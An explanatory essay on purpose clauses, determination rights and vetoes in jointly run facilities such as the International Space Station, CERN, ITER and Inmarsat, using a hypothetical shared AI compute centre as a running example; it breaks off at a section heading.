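# Use restrictions and veto rights in jointly funded and jointly operated technical infrastructure

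## Why partners limit the use of what they build together

States sometimes pay for and run a large technical facility together, such as a space station, particle accelerator, satellite system or supercomputer. The partners in such a *joint installation* usually agree on limits to what each may do with it. Some limits concern purpose, for example a ban on weapons work. Others are set through voting rights that let one partner or a group of partners block a use they dislike. Governments have bargained over both for decades, and researchers now propose similar limits for jointly owned AI projects.

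One such argument began in December 1986, when the Pentagon indicated that it might want to use the planned US space station. American officials had spent two years inviting Europe, Japan and Canada to join the project and had played down any military use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’*, the Pentagon had in mind research for the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. The magazine Aviation Week and Space Technology wrote that Washington would postpone the next round of talks until it had a position that denied the allies a veto over the Defense Department's participation. Europe planned to spend $2 billion on the station, Japan $1 billion and Canada $800 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). In April 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that the United States must be ready to "go forward alone"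 if the partners insisted on barring military work or on an equal say in operations.

### What partners gain by pooling

Partners usually share infrastructure because of its cost. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) reports that a new facility in physics, astronomy or space science now routinely costs billions of euros to build, followed by decades of running costs. Many of the funders surveyed said they were reaching a funding ceiling. In an interview for the thesis *Science Mega-Project Communities*, Mark Uhran, a NASA official for the space station until 2012, speaks of assets "for which no nation alone can bear the cost, or the risk".

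The American Academy of Arts and Sciences argues in *America and the International Future of Science* that a single country is unlikely to pay for the next generation of large facilities unless they have "direct ties to economic or national security interests". A government that expects a military return can often fund a facility alone, so the facilities that states share tend to be those presented to the partners as civil. A later military use upsets the terms on which the partners joined.

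Partners also bring people and know-how. UKRI, the British research funding agency, says the benefits of its subscriptions include access to instruments that no one country could develop alone and a reputation that draws talent to Britain. At NASA's first planning workshop for the station in 1981, participants listed both cost sharing and access to valuable foreign expertise (Logsdon 1998, *Together in Orbit*).

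Partners can also give a project legitimacy, though its value is harder to measure. NASA's planners told sceptical colleagues that foreign partners would win the station more support in the administration and in Congress. James Beggs, the agency's head, also argued that other nations would then spend their resources on cooperating with the United States rather than competing with it. But by mid-1983, Logsdon writes, NASA had found that foreign involvement was a weak selling point inside the US government, partly because security officials feared that technology would leak abroad. Partners may help a project more once it is under way, because governments find such collaborations difficult to end, which the OECD experts count as a source of stability.

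The remaining motive is supply. For a gravitational-wave detector in India, the United States is providing hardware, data and training while India provides the site, labour and materials, so neither has to supply everything itself. But a partner that supplies an essential part can also withhold it. Logsdon writes that in the early 1970s NASA decided not to rely on foreign partners for any part the Space Shuttle needed to fly.

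### Why sharing makes use contentious

A government that puts a billion dollars into a foreign-led project has to defend the spending at home. NASA's head of international affairs, Kenneth Pedersen, warned colleagues in 1982 that the partners would have to justify their spending by what they could do on the space station and by the work it brought to their industries. Cline, Finarelli and colleagues explain in *Beyond the ISS* that the station's negotiators arranged for the partners to barter because politicians in several partner states would have disliked sending cash abroad. Europe paid for its laboratory's shuttle launch by financing two connecting modules for NASA, which kept European money in European firms.

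Voters will ask where their money went and what it helped to do. If the United States, as the lead country, tests weapons technology on a station that Japanese taxpayers helped to build, a Japanese minister has to answer for it, even though no Japanese official chose the experiment. But if Japan can veto the test, the American government has to explain to its voters, who paid the most, why a foreign government should have a vote on their defence.

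Cline and colleagues point out that a space station is one integrated facility with limited room, electricity and crew time. A computing centre with one power supply and one staff is much the same. Whoever runs an experiment in such a facility uses what the other partners have provided, so those partners find it hard to say that they had no part in it. Letting each partner do as it likes with its own share would therefore suit separate laboratories better than a shared facility.

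The planners of 1986 had expected this. In May 1982 Pedersen had asked NASA's leadership whether foreign involvement was consistent with possible military use. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, later listed protecting national security interests among the issues to consider when structuring large scientific collaborations. Raising the matter early is risky, because a frank answer may drive off either the partners or the defence ministry, and planners who are still looking for money want to keep both. Logsdon describes NASA in this position.

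### Paying, hosting and operating

Partners gain control over a joint installation by funding it, hosting it or operating it, and these roles can fall to different partners. Suppose that three countries, Arden, Brava and Corin, build a computing centre. Arden pays 60 per cent of the bill, Brava 25 and Corin 15. As the largest contributor, Arden is the *lead partner*. A lead partner usually manages the installation as well, but here Corin's national computing institute runs the machines because Corin has the most experienced engineers. The centre is in Brava, which has cold air and cheap hydropower, and this makes Brava the *host state*.

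Arden's defence ministry asks for two weeks of machine time to train software that picks out tanks in satellite pictures, and the other two partners object. Arden can threaten to withhold next year's instalment, which is a serious threat but would take effect slowly because the installed machines would keep running. Brava can act immediately, since its police can close the building, its grid operator can cut the power and its customs officers can stop replacement parts at the border. Corin's engineers schedule the jobs and hold the administrator accounts, so they can leave Arden's request at the back of the queue for months. They could also run a job for their own army at night, and the partners who pay for the electricity might never find out.

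How projects distribute these powers depends largely on their legal form. When an American university and a research funding agency run a facility with foreign participants, as with the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, the OECD experts consider the arrangement flexible but find "no real international governance". An international organisation such as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is more stable but takes a very long time to negotiate into existence. A company based on an international agreement falls between the two, since it is stable but exposed to the troubles of its main members.

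A host also contributes infrastructure and support. The planners of the International Linear Collider, a proposed particle accelerator, had no host laboratory to provide these, and Foster (2010), in *ILC Governance*, treats this as a source of scientific, technical and political difficulty. A state that offers the site therefore contributes something valuable even if it pays little, and it can ask for influence in return.

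### The four questions

Before Arden, Brava and Corin switch the machines on, they have to settle which uses are permitted, who judges a disputed use, how they will make decisions, and what a dissatisfied partner can do. Every group of partners faces these questions, and a group that leaves one open will probably have to answer it during a dispute.

A *use restriction* is any rule that limits what the installation or its output may be used for, such as "no work on nuclear weapons". The broadest restriction is often a *purpose clause*, the treaty sentence that states the permitted purposes. "Peaceful purposes" is the classic wording, and partners can agree on it while meaning different things. Early in 1987 the State Department announced that all the space station partners had confirmed the phrase, while a source told the Los Angeles Times that Washington still wanted to preserve its options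 for Pentagon research on the American parts (*Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*). Cline and colleagues defend such vagueness as "constructive ambiguity" that lets negotiators get past a deadlock, though it leaves the disagreement for others to resolve.

Much of the difficulty comes from *dual-use* technology, which has both civil and military uses. A program that computes the flow of air over a wing can be used to design an airliner or a cruise missile. A rule against military *users* would keep out the air force but let in a civilian contractor running the same program. If the rule instead bars military *purposes*, someone has to find out what the contractor wants the results for.

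Restrictions on products matter most when a partner can take the product away from the shared facility. The three countries' centre supplies *compute*, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models (for example, ten thousand chips for three months). Suppose the partners use it to build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The result is a file of *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. If Arden takes home a usable copy, it can run the model on its own machines, for example to plan military operations, and Brava and Corin cannot shut it down. A rule about the use of the centre does not cover that copy unless the partners have extended the rule to the weights.

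The *determination right* is the right to decide whether a particular planned use satisfies the purpose clause. If Arden has promised peaceful use and also judges whether its tank-spotting software qualifies, it largely decides how much the promise restrains it, whereas if Brava judges, Brava can stop the project. Because the same wording can have such different effects, a partner may sensibly accept a vague clause in exchange for the right to apply it. The three partners could also leave the decision to a majority vote or an outside panel, but a defence ministry is unlikely to want to describe a secret project to the other partners or to outsiders.

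The OECD experts describe two common models for decisions in general: one vote for each partner, or votes weighted by a scheme fixed in advance, which can be hard to change later. A *veto* is one partner's power to stop a decision or a use by refusing consent. If all three countries must agree to each new user, each has a veto. Vote weights can also give a partner a veto that is not written into the agreement. Suppose the three countries weight their votes by contribution and require two thirds to pass a decision. Arden, with 60 per cent, cannot pass anything alone, but Brava and Corin have only 40 per cent between them and cannot pass anything without Arden. Arden therefore has a veto, and neither of the others does. This is an *asymmetric veto*, one that only some partners hold or that reaches further for one partner than for another.

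Brava and Corin together hold more than a third of the votes, so they can stop Arden if they stay united. They form a *blocking minority*, a group with enough votes to stop a decision though none of its members has a veto alone. A voting rule can protect both large and small contributors, as it did in CERN's Finance Committee. To recommend the scale of contributions in CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), the committee needed two thirds of all the member states and at least 51 per cent of all contributions. Members that together paid just over 49 per cent could therefore block the recommendation, however few they were, and so could just over a third of the members, however little they paid. Because CERN counted all the members and not just those voting, an abstention had the effect of a no. The Council then had to approve the scale but needed only two thirds of the members, so the large contributors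 had extra protection only in the committee.

A partner with the *final say* has the right to decide when the partners fail to agree, as in "If the three countries do not agree within thirty days, Arden decides." This is stronger than a veto, which only lets a partner block a decision, because Arden could go ahead with its tank software even if both other countries objected. There is still a respectable case for a final say. Cline and colleagues advise future negotiators to give every partner a voice but also to avoid deadlock, above all on operational matters, and an installation is badly designed if a small contributor can hold up an urgent repair. However, partners may disagree about whether a decision is operational.

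A partner that has lost the argument can protest, go to arbitration if the agreement provides for it, withhold money or staff, or leave. The OECD experts suggest that partners agree beforehand on concrete steps for specified events such as a departure, because a "legally binding" agreement between governments may have little practical effect when nobody can enforce it. Leaving also hurts the partners who stay. After cooperation with Russia was suspended, the other members of FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Germany, faced higher costs. After the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, the facility managers in the OECD survey mostly wanted firm agreements, though the experts warn that a rigid text becomes a burden when partners need to change it. The survey covered illustrative cases rather than a representative sample, so it is better evidence of what managers worry about than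 of which design works best.

Partners can put some of their answers in a *side arrangement*, which is a letter, minute or annex that adjusts the main agreement but stands outside its text. For example, Arden's foreign minister might write to Brava's, promising to ask before any military use of the centre, while the agreement refers only to peaceful purposes. The two ministers may publish the letter, keep it private or classify it. Unless they publish it, Corin's parliament could approve the agreement without knowing that Brava had obtained a promise that Corin had not.

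## What clauses such as "peaceful purposes" forbid

Arden, Brava and Corin could base the purpose clause for their computing centre on earlier agreements, which have used at least four kinds of wording. Some partners banned military work and required the installation to publish its results. Others promised to use the installation only for peaceful purposes, or for peaceful purposes in accordance with international law. The members of one satellite system excluded military purposes from only one type of service. These clauses forbid different things, and governments disagree about what "peaceful purposes" means.

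### The wording of the clauses

CERN's founders chose the strictest wording. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), "The Organization shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It must also publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The British foreign ministry's copy of the original text (FCDO, 1960) has the same clause, so the members kept it when they later amended the convention.

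CERN's duty to publish its results makes its ban on military work easier to enforce. A defence ministry usually wants results that its rivals lack, so it gains little from a laboratory that publishes everything. Outsiders can also check CERN's published work against the ban. Article II also limits CERN to a list of activities, chiefly building and running accelerators for research on high-energy particles. A project to improve a radar would fall outside that list even if no army had asked for it. Every member must accept an amendment to the convention in writing, so each can veto any loosening of the ban.

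The ban applies only to CERN, so its members may still do military research at home. Article III also lets them withhold scientific information if they consider that sharing it would harm their security.

Several partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, have nuclear weapons, and hydrogen bombs rely on fusion. Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Article 20 requires the organisation and its members to use any "material, equipment or technology generated or received" under the agreement "solely for peaceful purposes". They may not pass it to a third party for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose.

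This clause is broader than CERN's because it binds the member states and still applies to equipment that leaves the site. It will bind France even after the organisation hands over the disused reactor for dismantling. But it exempts technology that a member has acquired or developed independently of the agreement, so a government can continue weapons research in the same field with its own equipment.

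The ITER partners did not define "peaceful" in Article 20. They left the policy on peaceful uses to the ITER Council, which must adopt it unanimously. All seven partners have seats on the Council, so each can block a definition it dislikes. If two partners disagree over a use, they must consult and may ask for mediation, but they go to arbitration only if they both agree to it.

Inmarsat, which began operating in 1979, provided satellite communications for ships. Article 3 of its convention, in the United Nations Treaty Series, contains one sentence on the matter: "The Organization shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes." This binds the organisation that owned the satellite capacity but doesn't specify what a ship's crew may do with it. Inmarsat's lawyers did not take the view that the organisation acted peacefully whenever it relayed a paid call, whatever the callers discussed. That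 reading is arguable, but under it the clause would have prohibited very little.

The members later privatised the satellite business and kept a public body, now called IMSO, to supervise it (Lyall, 2004). Article 3 of the consolidated convention (IMSO, 2024) still commits the organisation to act exclusively for peaceful purposes, but it now oversees satellite services for maritime safety instead of running the satellites.

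Other partners have added a reference to law. Petras notes in *Military use of the International Space Station* that the station partners agreed in 1988 on use "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law". The UK government's *Framework Agreement Research Development Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2025) limits joint research on new reactors to peaceful purposes and adds non-proliferation objectives and the parties' obligations under them. This addition tightens the clause, because non-proliferation treaties contain specific bans. A general reference to international law may instead loosen it. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence, so a government can argue that lawful military defence is peaceful.

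The 1971 agreement of Intelsat, which ran a global network of communications satellites, did not contain the phrase "peaceful purposes", according to *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (Gantt, 2003). Intelsat's main business was public telecommunications, such as telephone calls, telex, data and television. It could also provide "specialized telecommunications services", but not for military purposes. Armed forces could therefore use the public telephone service like any other customer, but could not order specialised services for military use. Eutelsat, the European satellite organisation, adopted a similar exclusion.

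Gantt adds that Intelsat's public service carried both private and government communications, which in practice nobody could tell apart. A ban on military telephone calls would therefore have been almost impossible to enforce. A ban on a separate military service is more practical, because the customer has to ask for the service before using it.

### Non-military or non-aggressive

The *non-military* reading of "peaceful purposes" excludes all military activity, while the *non-aggressive* reading excludes only attacks and threats that international law forbids. Under the non-aggressive reading, an army could use the installation to guard a border or photograph a neighbour's airfields. Petras writes that the United States supports this reading and that the space station partners disagree about what "peaceful purposes" means for the station.

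Supporters of the non-military reading can point to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which both superpowers signed. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits measures of a military nature, such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly requires states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids them to build military bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres there. On this argument, the drafters of the space treaty borrowed the phrase from the Antarctic Treaty and kept its meaning.

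However, the drafters of the later treaty copied the Antarctic Treaty's specific bans but left out its general ban on military measures. If "peaceful" already meant non-military, they would not have needed to ban bases and manoeuvres separately. But both treaties expressly allow military personnel to do scientific research, which would hardly be necessary if peaceful use included ordinary military activity. The list of bans fits either reading, because drafters may list examples to explain a word or to add to it. The general ban settles the matter for Antarctica, but it gives only modest support to the non-military reading of a treaty without such a ban.

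Gantt, a Washington lawyer, sets out the American case that military uses are compatible with "peaceful purposes" if they serve defence. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law, including the UN Charter, and Article 51 of the Charter recognises their right to defend themselves. He argues that this right must include preparing for defence, with armed forces and the equipment they need.

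Opponents object that this argument makes the word "peaceful" redundant, since the UN Charter already forbids aggression everywhere. The argument has a further weakness when applied to a joint installation, because a state can keep its right of self-defence and still promise not to exercise it from a particular place or with particular equipment, as the parties to the Antarctic Treaty did. Defence is lawful under Article 51, but that does not show that the partners agreed to let one of them use their common property for it.

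Gantt also relies on where each part of Article IV applies. The ban on placing weapons in orbit covers only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, while the sentence about peaceful purposes covers the Moon and other celestial bodies. He concludes that Article IV does not prohibit reconnaissance satellites or defensive lasers in Earth orbit. According to a 2021 article in War on the Rocks, space law also leaves states considerable leeway for military activity. But because Gantt's argument depends on the peaceful-purposes rule not applying in orbit, it is of little help in interpreting "peaceful" at Inmarsat, whose members imposed the rule on everything the organisation did.

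The remaining argument comes from state practice. Gantt points out that governments sent military communications through Intelsat, and that any naval use of Inmarsat could suggest that "peaceful" means "non-aggressive" there too. Beaulieu (2023), a US Air Force lawyer, sees a trend towards widespread acceptance that states may lawfully use civil and commercial satellites for military purposes.

This is good evidence that states tolerate military use of civil satellites, but weaker evidence of what they meant by "peaceful purposes", because Intelsat's agreement did not contain the phrase. Gantt himself says that nobody could pick out the military traffic on Intelsat, and a government does not necessarily accept a use it cannot detect. The trend Beaulieu describes concerns satellites in general, so it does not establish what the members of a particular organisation promised one another.

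The non-aggressive reading is therefore better supported for Earth orbit in general. For a joint installation with its own treaty, the phrase "peaceful purposes" alone does not settle which reading applies, so partners who want a particular one would be wise to state it explicitly.

### Four tests for a proposed use

Partners who agree on what a clause means still have to decide which facts determine whether it allows a use. They can look at who the user is, who pays, what the user does on the installation, or what someone later does with the result.

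A *user test* forbids use of the installation by military people or bodies. An operator can apply it easily by checking an employer or a contract, but it is also easy to evade. Petras gives the example of a civilian space crew that could take photographs of military value as well as officers could. The test also excludes soldiers whose work has no military value.

A *payer test* classifies work by whose budget funds it. Accountants can trace a direct grant from a defence ministry, but the ministry may be able to route the money through a university or civilian agency. The test also excludes harmless research that the ministry funds, such as a study of whale migration.

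Under an *activity test*, whether a use is allowed depends on what the user does, regardless of who employs or pays him. This is closer to what most partners worry about, but someone has to understand the experiment and may need to see confidential details. With dual-use work, such as the airflow program that serves both airliners and cruise missiles, the test can fail to settle whether the use is allowed even when the inspector sees everything.

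Under a *later-use test*, whether work is allowed depends on how its product is eventually used. The test can cover a weapon that began as innocent research, but nobody can fully apply it in advance, and an operator that tries to apply it afterwards has to track the product for years. Partners can do this for objects that they can count and label, but ideas are much harder to track.

### An officer doing basic physics

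Suppose a navy gives a lieutenant two years' leave to measure a particle's decay at CERN, and she publishes everything. She fails a user test because she is an officer, and she also fails a strict payer test if the navy still pays her salary. She passes an activity test because the measurement is basic physics. Nobody can say at the time how the results will later be used.

CERN's clause allows her to take part because it concerns "work for military requirements" and does not ban military people. It would forbid the measurement if the navy had ordered it because it needed the number for a weapon, even if the experiment looked identical and the results still appeared in a journal. Whether the clause forbids an experiment therefore depends partly on why someone wants it done, which an inspector cannot always tell from the apparatus.

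Other articles of the convention reduce the risk that the navy directs her research. If she joins the staff, she may not take instructions from any government in her duties for CERN. If she comes as an invited guest, she works under the authority of the Director-General. The Director-General may accept a gift from her navy only if its conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. The convention does not ban military money, but it restricts the influence that comes with it.

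A peaceful-purposes clause would also permit her work on either reading. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty both expressly allow military personnel to do scientific research, so even the treaties that supporters of the non-military reading rely on do not judge a use solely by who carries it out. Partners who object to military personnel in the laboratory would need a separate rule to exclude them.

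### A published result that ends up in a weapon

Suppose a CERN team publishes a better way to detect faint radiation, and ten years later an arms manufacturer uses it in a missile. CERN would not have broken its convention, because it did no work for military requirements and had to make the result generally available, including to arms manufacturers. Its founders gave up control of later use in return for openness, which at least prevents any one member from using the shared laboratory as a private source of military knowledge.

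The same history could lead to a breach at ITER. If engineers developed a heat-resistant alloy for the reactor wall and a member's weapons laboratory took a batch home for a warhead, the member would violate Article 20 on the non-military reading, because the alloy is material generated under the agreement. On the non-aggressive reading, its government could reply that the warhead serves only to deter an attack. That defence would be less convincing if the member gave a nuclear warhead made with the alloy to another state, because Article 20 specifically forbids transfers for nuclear weapons.

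Publication makes Article 20 harder to apply to the alloy. Under Article 10 of the ITER agreement, the organisation must publish its scientific results or make them widely available after a reasonable period, which allows time to secure patents and similar protection. If the alloy's recipe appears in a journal, a company in a non-member state can copy it because the agreement does not bind that company. A member's weapons laboratory may still be using "technology generated" under the agreement, but it can claim to have developed its alloy independently, and the other partners would struggle to prove otherwise. In practice, Article 20 is therefore likely to restrain the use of hardware and unpublished know-how more than the use of published science.

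### A warship on a civil satellite system

*Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995), written by Inmarsat's general counsel at the time, describes two successive interpretations of how the organisation's peaceful-purposes clause applied to users in armed conflict. Previously, a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety communications and other humanitarian purposes. By 1995 Inmarsat also allowed use by peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the auspices of the UN Security Council, even if they were fighting to accomplish their mission. Auckenthaler cites Wolf von Noorden's article "INMARSAT Use by Armed Forces", in the *Journal of Space Law*, for the change.

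Neither interpretation matches the non-military or the non-aggressive reading, the two that scholars debate. The earlier rule, as Auckenthaler states it, barred ships in armed conflict from using the system. It was more permissive than the non-military reading because it did not exclude a warship on a peacetime voyage. But it barred even a ship defending its country against an invasion, which the non-aggressive reading would have allowed. The 1995 interpretation added an exception for forces backed by the Security Council, but did not mention states that fight on their own authority.

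Two wars show how much the choice of interpretation matters. In 1982 Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina and claimed the right of self-defence. The Security Council had demanded that Argentina withdraw but had not authorised Britain to use force. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means". The table applies each interpretation to a message that a navy might send through Inmarsat during these wars or in peacetime.

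| Message | Non-military reading | Inmarsat's earlier rule | Inmarsat's rule by 1995 | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress call from a warship in battle | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fleet orders in peacetime | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Allowed |
| Orders to the British fleet, 1982 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if Britain acted in self-defence |
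| Orders to a coalition warship, 1991 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The 1991 coalition is only a probable case because its governments kept command of their own forces, so a lawyer could dispute whether the Council's authorisation put those forces under its "auspices".

Britain's use of Inmarsat in 1982 fits the earlier rule poorly. That October the defence minister Peter Blaker told Parliament that the task force had sent still pictures home through Inmarsat (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 October 1982 vol 29 cc163-4W*, 1982). The equipment had reached the South Atlantic on the liner Canberra. Blaker said that sending such pictures was a well-established procedure on ships with the right terminal, and he gave no sign that he thought it improper. Yet pictures from a fleet at war are not distress calls and, in most cases, are not humanitarian messages. Auckenthaler does not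 date the earlier rule, so Inmarsat may not have settled on it by then.

Blaker's answer concerned pictures and did not show whether Inmarsat carried orders. RNZN Comms' *Satcom at Sea*, a naval history page, reports that the merchant ships Britain requisitioned for the war received commercial maritime satellite terminals instead of specialised naval equipment. The ships presumably used these terminals for some wartime business, but the page does not describe the messages.

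A test based on who the user is can also fail at sea, since a merchant ship with a civilian crew may be carrying troops to a landing, and a warship may be calling for a doctor. Inmarsat's earlier rule was sensible because it depended on whether the ship was involved in a conflict and what the message was for. But Inmarsat would have had trouble checking the content of private calls, so the rule must have depended heavily on the honesty of users and their governments. Gantt notes that the convention made each government responsible for ensuring that the national body investing in Inmarsat respected the treaty, so Britain would have had to police the British investor during its own war.

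Inmarsat changed its position on use by UN forces by reinterpreting the clause. A formal amendment would have needed ratification by two thirds of the member states, representing two thirds of the investment. An earlier amendment, to let Inmarsat serve aircraft, had taken four years to ratify. IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation* reports that both the member states and the staff accepted the new interpretation, although a wiki is a weak source for this.

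### Which wording settles which case

CERN's wording is the clearest for a laboratory. It does not exclude the lieutenant or forbid building a missile from a published result. Applied to a satellite system, a ban on "work for military requirements" would forbid sending orders to a fleet in peace or war, so nobody would have to decide who was the aggressor. But CERN's duty to publish would not work for a telephone network, so the operator would lose the best means of checking that users comply.

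Only ITER's wording deals with later use, and it is firmest on nuclear weapons for a third party. The partners would still have to define "peaceful" for conventional weapons and for a member that claims to be arming in self-defence. Adding "in accordance with international law" would probably help the government that wants the weapon, because it could then cite the UN Charter.

Under Intelsat's exclusion, the warship's captain may make an ordinary call during a battle, but the navy may not order a specialised military service even in peacetime. This rule provides little control over military use, but the operator can apply it without listening to anyone's calls.

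On its own, a promise of "peaceful purposes" settles only the easy cases. It allows the lieutenant's physics research and forbids an unlawful attack, but the same wording in Inmarsat's convention was first read as barring UN forces in combat from using the system and later as allowing them to. If partners choose the phrase for its flexibility, the result will depend on who has the right to interpret it.

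## The space station agreement: who decides whether a use is peaceful

On 29 September 1988 the United States, Canada, Japan and nine European states signed an agreement to build a space station "for peaceful purposes". They did not define the phrase, but they gave each partner the right to decide whether a use of the parts it supplied was peaceful. The United States would judge uses of the American laboratory, and Japan would judge uses of the Japanese one. The partners had argued for almost two years before settling on this rule. Kevin Spradling's thesis *Military Use of the International Space Station* (1988), which he wrote at McGill University as a US Air Force student, traces the argument through the successive American drafts.

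### NASA's assurances

The partners had less reason to be surprised by the Pentagon's December 1986 demand than their protests suggested. The Defense Department had taken part in the station's preliminary design studies in 1982 and 1983 and contributed a little money. By mid-1983 it had concluded that it did not need the station and would not help pay for it. When President Reagan announced the programme in January 1984, the press reported that the Pentagon had vehemently opposed it, fearing the station would take money from the space shuttle. NASA officials repeatedly told Congress that the military was not interested.

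Neither NASA nor the Pentagon ever promised that the military would not use the station. In March 1984 NASA's James Beggs wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz about the invitation to the partners. Beggs said that nobody contemplated military use, but that the station would be "open to any paying customers", including the Defense Department, for peaceful purposes. He added that the partners understood and accepted this. The Pentagon reportedly told NASA that it would find uses for the station once it existed. A NASA official publicly acknowledged this in 1985, though he predicted that the military would prefer its own stations and orbits.

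Each government interpreted these statements to suit its domestic politics. In 1986 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research advised its government that the station had no connection with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence programme. This may have been true at the time, but it implied that nobody would do missile-defence research on the station, and the United States had given no such assurance.

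The Pentagon intervened because of a dispute about management. By November 1986 the talks had stalled, partly because Europe, Japan and Canada wanted to run the station by consensus while NASA wanted to be able to overrule the group. Because of the deadlock, the drafts went to an interagency committee that included the Pentagon, a review NASA had tried to avoid. Within days the Pentagon said publicly that it feared NASA would accept a management structure that let foreign governments limit American military access. Spradling thinks the Pentagon's main aim was to keep the station available for SDI research.

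### The draft of February 1987

In January and February 1987 Washington sent each partner a new draft. It kept the promise of peaceful purposes but added that every partner could use its share of the station for any purpose, which for the United States included national security. A partner needed consent only if the use affected the "foreign policy or national security interests" of the United States or of the partner that had supplied the *element* (a part of the station that one partner provides, such as a laboratory).

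The draft gave the United States a veto over some uses of laboratories that other governments had built and paid for, but gave those governments no equivalent veto over the American laboratory. If the Pentagon wanted to test a missile-tracking sensor, Europe could refuse the use of the European laboratory, but nobody could object to a test in the American one. If Europe invited a Soviet institute to grow crystals in the European laboratory, Washington could forbid it on foreign-policy grounds.

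The partners also objected that "national security" was vague and covered more than research, so the United States might have run a military command post from the station. Yet no partner demanded a complete ban on Pentagon use. One Japanese official reportedly said that "small" military research projects might be acceptable, though others insisted that the station was for peaceful purposes only. The main disagreement was over who would decide. The European Space Agency wanted the partners to classify each doubtful use by consensus, which would have let as many as 14 countries review American military projects, and the Pentagon refused.

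The partners could hardly have agreed on a definition of "peaceful", because their official interpretations differed. In 1986 Canada told the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral arms-control forum in Geneva, that it favoured the non-aggressive reading, as the United States did. Japan's parliament had resolved in 1969 that the country would use space exclusively for peaceful purposes, which the responsible minister explained as non-military. In 1985 the prime minister loosened that reading by excluding only technology used directly for killing or destruction. The European signatories all belonged to NATO and already used military satellites, but several had doubts about the US Strategic Defense Initiative. The strict Japanese definition would have excluded the Pentagon, and any definition it accepted would have caused trouble in Japan.

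### Moving "national security" out of the treaty

In April 1987, after the Pentagon had repeated its demands in public, NASA pressed for a decision within the US government. The Pentagon expected Reagan to side with NASA and accepted a compromise. The next American draft no longer mentioned national security in the article on use. It added "in accordance with international law" to the purpose clause and left management details to separate memoranda between NASA and each partner's space agency.

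The missing words reappeared in an *agreed minute*, a record of a shared understanding that the governments would attach to the agreement. Each partner would judge which activities in its own elements were peaceful, and could use the station's common infrastructure according to its own interpretation of "peaceful". The minute expressly permitted national security uses.

Spradling considers this a small concession in substance. That is a little harsh, since partners that judged uses of their own laboratories no longer faced the American veto contained in the February draft. But he is right that the change was mainly in form. The Pentagon had written permission, and a minister could now present parliament with a treaty that did not mention military use.

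Washington insisted on a separate agreement with each partner, which strengthened its bargaining position, until mid-1987, when it gave in to the partners' demand for a single text. Some negotiators remained uneasy about the military language. They saw that a dozen governments could each judge the same experiment differently, and that a government proposing a military use would itself decide whether that use was peaceful.

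After a session in February 1988, the Americans rearranged the text again. They moved the rule about who judges a use from the agreed minute into the treaty itself and replaced the minute with an exchange of letters. This left the words "national security" further removed from the treaty. Spradling thinks the minute would probably have counted as part of the agreement, whereas the letters did not.

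Sweden, Austria and Switzerland dropped out before the signing, officially for financial reasons. Sweden and Switzerland later joined the 1998 agreement, which kept the same rule on peaceful use, so they probably did not find the rule unacceptable, though the Cold War had ended by then.

### The determination right by element

Under Article 9.8(b) of the signed agreement, the partner that provides an element "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes" (*Overeenkomst tussen de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, de Lidstaten van het Europees*, in the Dutch government's treaty series, the Tractatenblad, 1989). However, no partner may invoke this right to prevent another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure.

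On the crewed part of the station, infrastructure meant nearly everything except the three laboratories and two external attachment points for equipment. It included the control facilities, the maintenance systems, the *resource nodes* (modules with viewing ports) and Canada's robotic servicing equipment. The table compares the February draft with the signed rule.

| Proposed use | US draft, February 1987 | Signed agreement, 1988 |
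|---|---|---|
| US military research in the US laboratory | No other partner can block it | The United States judges |
| US military research in the European laboratory | Europe can block it if it affects European foreign policy or security interests | Europe judges |
| European research in the European laboratory | The United States can block it if it affects American foreign policy or security interests | Europe judges |
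| US military use of Canada's robotic equipment | Canada could probably have blocked it on the same grounds as Europe | Canada cannot use the determination right to block it |

A partner that judges a use to be peaceful still needs the means to carry it out. The partners therefore also divided the station's resources, chiefly crew time and electrical power, after setting aside what the station needed for upkeep. Spradling gives the shares as 70 per cent for the United States, 13 per cent each for Europe and Japan, and 3 per cent for Canada. These add up to 99, presumably because he rounded them. The United States could therefore spend about 70 of every 100 crew hours left for research on military work in its own laboratory without asking another partner for time.

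The United States kept the use of 97 per cent of its own laboratory and gave Canada the remaining 3 per cent. Europe and Japan each gave the United States a fixed share of their laboratories in return for power and other resources, but kept the right to decide whether a use there was peaceful. If the Pentagon wanted to use American time in the Japanese laboratory, Japan would make that decision. A partner could sell or barter its share, so Japan could also refuse to sell the Americans more time.

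Article 9.8(b) sets no standard for the provider's decision. States must perform treaties in good faith, so a government could in principle break the agreement by calling an obvious attack peaceful. But the other partners couldn't take the case to any court without that government's consent, so for most purposes the provider's decision was final.

### What the letters confirmed

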